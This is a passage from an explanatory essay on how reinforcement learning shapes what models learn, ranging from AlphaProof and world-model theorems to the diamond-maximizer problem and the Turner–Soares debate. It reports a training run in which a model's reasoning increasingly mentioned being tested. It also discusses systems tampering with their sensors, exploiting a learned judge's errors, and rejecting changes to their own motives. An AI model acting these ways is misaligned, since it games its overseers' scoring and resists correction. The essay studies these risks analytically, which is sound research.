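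Partial credit seems to have made the model's first successes possible, though it didn't teach the model the solution. Each training step included 768 attempts, so at a success rate of one in 10,000, a fully correct factory would appear about once every 13 steps, and the strict reward could then reinforce it. Two rewards for the same goal can also score failures differently. A perfect factory gets the highest score under both, but only partial credit distinguished between the model's early failures.

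Training on related puzzles could replace partial credit, depending on how those puzzles resembled the target family. After some basic puzzles, the model trained on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Puzzles about matching repeated patterns led to near-complete success on the target family, but puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits and compared numbers did not. In a harder family, the model never got any factory fully right, even with partial credit.

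Sun and colleagues also tested how far such learning extends, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on six basic kinds of simulation, the model solved 60–70% of some combinations it hadn't trained on, compared with almost none before. These results are much better than those in *OMEGA*, which several of the same researchers had worked on. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining is easier in code because a program can join two existing modules, while a mathematics problem may need a new idea. The model still scored near zero on simulations that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting state that makes the motion repeat perfectly.

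These results contradict the claim that reward can never enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, at least if "couldn't solve" means failing in all of 128 attempts. They don't show that the model invented its solution from nothing. It could already write programs and probably knew about matching patterns in text, which may be why the related pattern puzzles helped. The researchers did not examine its activations, so it is unknown whether the sudden jump coincided with a new internal representation.

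### AlphaProof's easier variants

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model's pretraining with AlphaZero's training loop. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Its 3-billion-parameter network has two outputs, as AlphaZero's does. One suggests the next proof step, and the other estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses both to look for a complete proof.

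The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then imitated about 300,000 steps from human proofs, and only then trained on its own attempts. In chess, self-play reaches all other positions from a single starting position, but training in mathematics needs a supply of problems. The researchers had another language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements.

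Many of these translations were presumably inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still learn from them. The training program randomly assigns it to prove or disprove each statement, so it can still succeed when a translation error has made the statement false. Each step gives a reward of −1, which encourages short proofs. Since this reward is the same for every step, the informative feedback comes when Lean confirms a complete proof or disproof.

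AlphaProof cannot solve some problems even with a long search, so it has no successful attempt to learn from. It then generates many variants of the problem, including simpler and more general versions, and trains on them in the same way before returning to the original. AlphaProof can solve some of these variants, so they give it successes to learn from, much as partial credit did for the factories. On two difficult test sets, this method solved about 15 percentage points more of the problems than a 12-hour search on one of Google's AI chips, though it used far more computing. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached a silver medallist's score after several days of computation.

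AlphaProof's results also bear on the dispute over pass@k, because a longer search gives a system more chances, much as more samples do. If reward only made existing solutions easier to find, an early version with a large enough search should match a later one. Hubert and colleagues report that the final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, while earlier versions did not reach that level even with vastly more search. Within the search budgets they tried, training with reward therefore expanded what the system could prove, but the comparison doesn't show which mathematical concepts the network had gained.

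### Learning about being tested

Rewarded models can also start to reason differently about their own situation. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. They measured evaluation awareness by how often the model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility that it was being tested.

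This measure depends on what the model writes down. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention tests more often without getting better at recognising them. The rise therefore shows that the model's reasoning changed during training, but not how much better the model became at telling tests from real use.

The model almost certainly already had the concept of a test, since the text language models learn from is full of exams, graders and experiments. The training run may have taught it to apply that concept to its own situation, much as the models Venhoff and colleagues studied seem to have learned when to use steps they already knew. Researchers could check this by fitting a probe to distinguish test situations from real ones at the start of the run and again at the end. If the probe did equally well both times, training probably changed how often the model used the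 distinction in its reasoning and left the underlying representation much as it was.

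## The diamond maximizer: a goal that no available test scores

In every case so far, people could write a program to score the result, for example by checking whether a king is in checkmate, whether the last counter has left a Nim board or whether a proof is valid. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) considered a goal that has no such program. He asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power and an otherwise rich and complicated world.

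Yudkowsky chose diamond because it seems easy to define. *Diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The agent's score for a whole history of the universe is roughly the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way. The problem is still extremely hard, which he takes as evidence that the complexity of human values is not the only obstacle to giving an AI system the right goal.

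AlphaZero acquired a concept of king safety because the concept helped it predict who would win. By the same reasoning, a system optimized to make diamond should acquire concepts of carbon, bonds and anything else needed to make it. Nobody has built a diamond maximizer, so the evidence for and against this inference comes from theorems, arguments and systems trained for other goals.

### Why a goal might bring its concepts with it

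The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. If this is true, a highly intelligent diamond maximizer is possible, and it would presumably need a concept of diamond. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* adds that the purpose comes before the concept, since no one would think of a piece of wood as a pawn without first having the game of chess.

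The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal can exist, not which ones training produces. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give a more precise argument in *General agents contain world models*, where they prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must encode a model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

The environment has a finite set of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state in full and can get from any state to any other. The probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ never changes. The agent is a deterministic policy, which takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action.

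A simple goal names a set of states and actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals put such subgoals in sequence or offer a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that for every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$, the policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\Pr(\psi \mid \pi) \geq (1 - \delta)\,\max_{\pi'} \Pr(\psi \mid \pi')$$

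With a failure rate $\delta$ of 0.1, for example, the agent has to succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible policy. The conclusion is that anyone who can query the policy with different goals can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(s' \mid s,a)\,(1 - P(s' \mid s,a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

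for any $n$ above 1. If the true probability is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and 0.024 for goals of depth 1,001.

The proof uses goals that force a choice. Suppose a press turns graphite into diamond in 35% of attempts. The questioner gives the agent two ways to succeed. It can take action $a$ first and then get diamond in at most $k$ of 20 attempts, or take action $b$ first and then get diamond in more than $k$. An optimal agent picks $b$ for every $k$ up to 6 and $a$ from 7 on, because 7 is the first number for which "at most $k$" is the likelier outcome. The questioner can then recover the 35% by dividing 7 by 20.

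Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the models extracted from them still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem assumes a competent agent and does not show that training will produce one. Similarly, a perfect Nim policy contains the knowledge of which positions are lost, since anyone could find out by having it play both sides, but Zhou and Riis's seven-heap program never learned such a policy. Richens and colleagues themselves conclude that training an agent to generalize across many real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

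The theorem also assumes that the states are given. In the press example, "diamond" is one of the states, which the agent can see and the questioner can name in a goal. The agent's choices then reveal how often the press makes diamond, but they don't explain how an agent could acquire the concept that a diamond maximizer needs to distinguish diamond from similar stones.

The theorem also requires broad competence. Its proof needs only $n$ well-chosen goals, but a diamond maximizer trains on one. The maximizer's many subgoals might make up for this, but the theorem does not show that they do. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is only good at reaching states on the next step, its policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Even a broadly competent agent can be ignorant of rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the same failure rate and a depth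 of 101 allow an error of 0.015, which is larger than the probability.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" is still an ambiguous term. In the theorem, it means a set of transition probabilities that someone can work out from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem does not establish how the agent uses the model, for example in planning. It also does not guarantee that a probe could read the model from a network's activations.

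Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. His version covers agents that choose at random and environments that the agent cannot fully see, provided the failure rate is below one half. It does not settle the case of a diamond hidden inside a rock, because the goals in his proof still refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. If the goals refer to observations instead, as they do for a system trained with a diamond detector, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the extreme case, where every state looks the same, the agent can learn nothing from what it sees.

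### A model only has to get the score right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out which parts of the world a model can get wrong without affecting an agent's plans. Many planning methods repeatedly update an estimate $v$ of how much future reward each state will bring:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

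Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount, and the average is over the policy's action $A$ and the next state $S'$. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a furnace makes diamond 70% of the time and moissanite, a different gem that looks much like it, the other 30%. A detector gives a reward of 1 for either stone. An agent that expects 10% diamond and 90% moissanite is badly wrong about the furnace, but its model predicts the same average reward as the true model, since $0.7 + 0.3 = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1$. If the detector rewarded only diamond, the true model would predict 0.7 and the wrong one 0.1, so the agent would have a reason to correct its model.

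The detector in this example could give dense feedback on a learnable target, because it distinguishes both gems from failed batches many times a day. Training could then produce every concept this reward requires without producing a concept of diamond. AlphaZero doesn't have this problem, because no position can pass for checkmate without being checkmate.

Additional tests would help. Grimm and colleagues prove that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain value equivalent to the true one, until it is the only one left. If the rewards are known, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave a set of possible transition models with a dimension of at most

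$$|\mathcal{S}|\left(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With three states and two actions, a transition model has 12 free numbers. Two policies and two functions leave at most six of them free, and a third function leaves none. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, since a wide variety of goals can pin down a model of the world, while a single goal can leave much of it undetermined.

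A network with limited capacity may even do better by ignoring distinctions that don't affect the reward. In small tasks such as balancing a pole, Grimm and colleagues found that models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state as well as possible, especially when the models had little capacity. They think the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise notes that conventional methods can spend effort modelling irrelevant parts of the environment.

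A diamond maximizer's reward may make the difference between diamond and a good fake irrelevant. Engineers could add tests for moissanite and every other fake they know of, but a system that can affect its own sensors could still earn reward by tampering with them. And no set of detectors could measure all the diamond in the universe.

### Writing the goal into a model

A simulation could provide an exact scorer. *Ontology identification* describes a model in which every atom has a number for its element and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A short program could count the carbon atoms (number 6) that are bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. In such a simulation, diamond is as well defined as checkmate, and an agent could train on it much as AlphaZero trained on chess.

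However, the real world does not come in this format. If the agent later discovers nuclear physics, its new model might contain protons and neutrons but no objects of type 6. The program would then count zero diamonds in every possible future, giving the agent no reason to prefer one plan to another. According to *ontology identification*, this is why the difficulty remains even for a precisely defined goal.

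de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis and proposes a way to resolve it. If $O_0$ is the old model, $O_1$ the new one and $U$ the agent's utility function over the states of $O_0$, the agent needs a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. It can then score new states with

$$U_1 = U \circ \phi$$

De Blanc looks for a pair of maps between the two models, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions about actions and sensor readings as closely as possible. These maps may be probabilistic.

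He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end, but then learns that there are five squares. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the middle square of the five about evenly between the two old middle squares. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, as one would hope.

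The ends are the easy case because the agent's sensors can identify them. Suppose the goal had been the third of the four squares, counting from the left. The same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five squares and about 0.5 to the third. That is sensible if the programmer meant "one step from the right end", but not if the programmer meant "two steps from the left end". Both descriptions fit the old model equally well, so it can't be used to tell which was intended.

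De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. It also requires someone to have written the goal into the first model. If the method worked perfectly, it could carry a concept of diamond from one model to the next, but it would not explain how the system got the concept. De Blanc rejects the alternative of defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, because any reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world.

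### Starting from a concept learned by prediction

Language models acquire many concepts by predicting human text, so a system could have a concept of diamond before it receives any reward. In 2022, Alex Turner proposed a training plan that relies on this. A large network would first learn to predict text and images and to imitate people. Trainers would then reward it for approaching diamonds, and later for completing harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, with a diamond at the end. They would sometimes replace the diamond with something else and penalize the network for approaching it, to discourage it from following shiny objects in general.

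Turner expects the reward to strengthen whatever in the network already responds to diamonds, since using an existing concept requires only a small change. Nobody would have to define diamond exactly. The resulting system would have several motives and would make a lot of diamond without maximizing it. Turner regards a pure diamond maximizer as an unnatural target that researchers should not have chosen as a test problem.

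Nate Soares criticized the plan in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, and Turner replied in the discussion. Soares expects training to produce a collection of substitutes for the intended goal, such as preferences for glittering things, stones cut in a certain style or being near diamonds. He also argues that tasks hard enough to make the system intelligent would reward motives unrelated to diamond, and that nothing guarantees the system will still pursue diamond once it reflects on its conflicting motives.

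Turner answers that such motives could exist alongside one for diamond. A system that chooses actions mainly by how much diamond they would produce would also reject a plan to change its motives, because the change would produce less diamond. He agrees that the right motive might not form properly in the first place and names this as a main way the proposal could fail.

The CoinRun results support both of them on this point. A network can detect coins without learning to pursue them, but moving the coin elsewhere in a few training levels made agents much less likely to ignore it. Turner's replacement objects could have a similar effect, at least for the substitutes that trainers think of. The experiments provide little evidence about whether the motive would survive reflection, because agents in CoinRun don't reflect on their motives.

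The system's concept of diamond might also change as it learns. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that concepts of everyday objects will stay fairly close to human ones, because there may be no better way to recognise such objects, but that concepts in physics and mathematics will be replaced by more useful ones, as has happened in human science. A motive based on the everyday concept of a diamond may therefore be more stable than a utility function that counts carbon atoms. But the motive would be vaguer about unusual cases, such as a film of diamond a few atoms thick, and a system that makes diamond on a large scale would face many of those.

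### Letting a learned judge keep score

Another way to supply the missing score is to train a second network as a judge. People would label examples as diamond or not diamond, and the judge would learn to predict their labels for new cases. It should be harder to fool than a single detector because it could use many kinds of evidence, including photographs, chemical tests and records of how a stone was made.

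However, a judge is still a detector, trained to predict people's labels. If people mistake some moissanite for diamond, the judge can predict their labels better by learning the same mistake. Even perfect labels cover only the cases that people have examined. A system trained to get high scores from the judge could find cases the judge gets wrong, much as the adversary found KataGo's weakness with rings, and correcting the known errors might still leave others.

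Defenders of learned judges can reply that training doesn't automatically find every error the judge makes. Training reinforces only what the system tries, so the judge has to be right only about situations that come up in training. This reply is more convincing for a system that acts on learned habits than for one that searches possible plans for the highest score, because such a search can reach situations that never came up in training.

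### Does AlphaZero pursue its reward?

AlphaZero combines learned habits with search, and people disagree about whether it pursues its reward. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward over completing its task when it could have only one. He argues that reward changes a network during training, but that this does not make reward the network's goal. In 2023 he added a note that the essay is about policy gradient methods that work without a model of the environment, which excludes AlphaZero.

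Critics consider AlphaZero a clear counterexample, because its search would choose by the true score if it had enough simulations. They see the network as a time-saving store of earlier search results, whose errors disappear with more search and training. They also note that programs with this kind of search give up pieces or territory when they are ahead if this makes the win more certain, and take risks when they are behind, because the reward depends on winning and not on the margin. A program that had learned to value captured pieces for their own sake would not play this way.

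People who extend Turner's view to AlphaZero reply that most of its searches end with an estimate from the network. The network learned to make these estimates from past rewards, but it could have learned to value something that only correlated with winning. They agree that a system would be optimizing reward if its choices came mostly from a search that used the true score directly, but they deny that AlphaZero works this way.

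The critics are right about unlimited search, but in KataGo's ring positions and on some Nim boards, even millions of simulations did not correct the network's mistakes.

Researchers could test the two views by reversing the scores after training, so that the checkmated side gets +1. When checkmate is only a few moves away, many simulations reach the end of the game and use the new score, so AlphaZero would probably try to get checkmated. In the opening, almost every simulation stops earlier and uses the network's estimate, which was learned from the original scores, so AlphaZero would probably still play to win. If so, AlphaZero pursues its reward when its search can reach the end of the game, and otherwise pursues a learned substitute.

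A diamond maximizer that worked like AlphaZero would lack an exact simulator like AlphaZero's rules program. It would have to search for plans using a learned model of the world, and it could score them only with a learned estimate of how much diamond there is. Running more simulations would make the system better at increasing that estimate, but would not correct errors in it.
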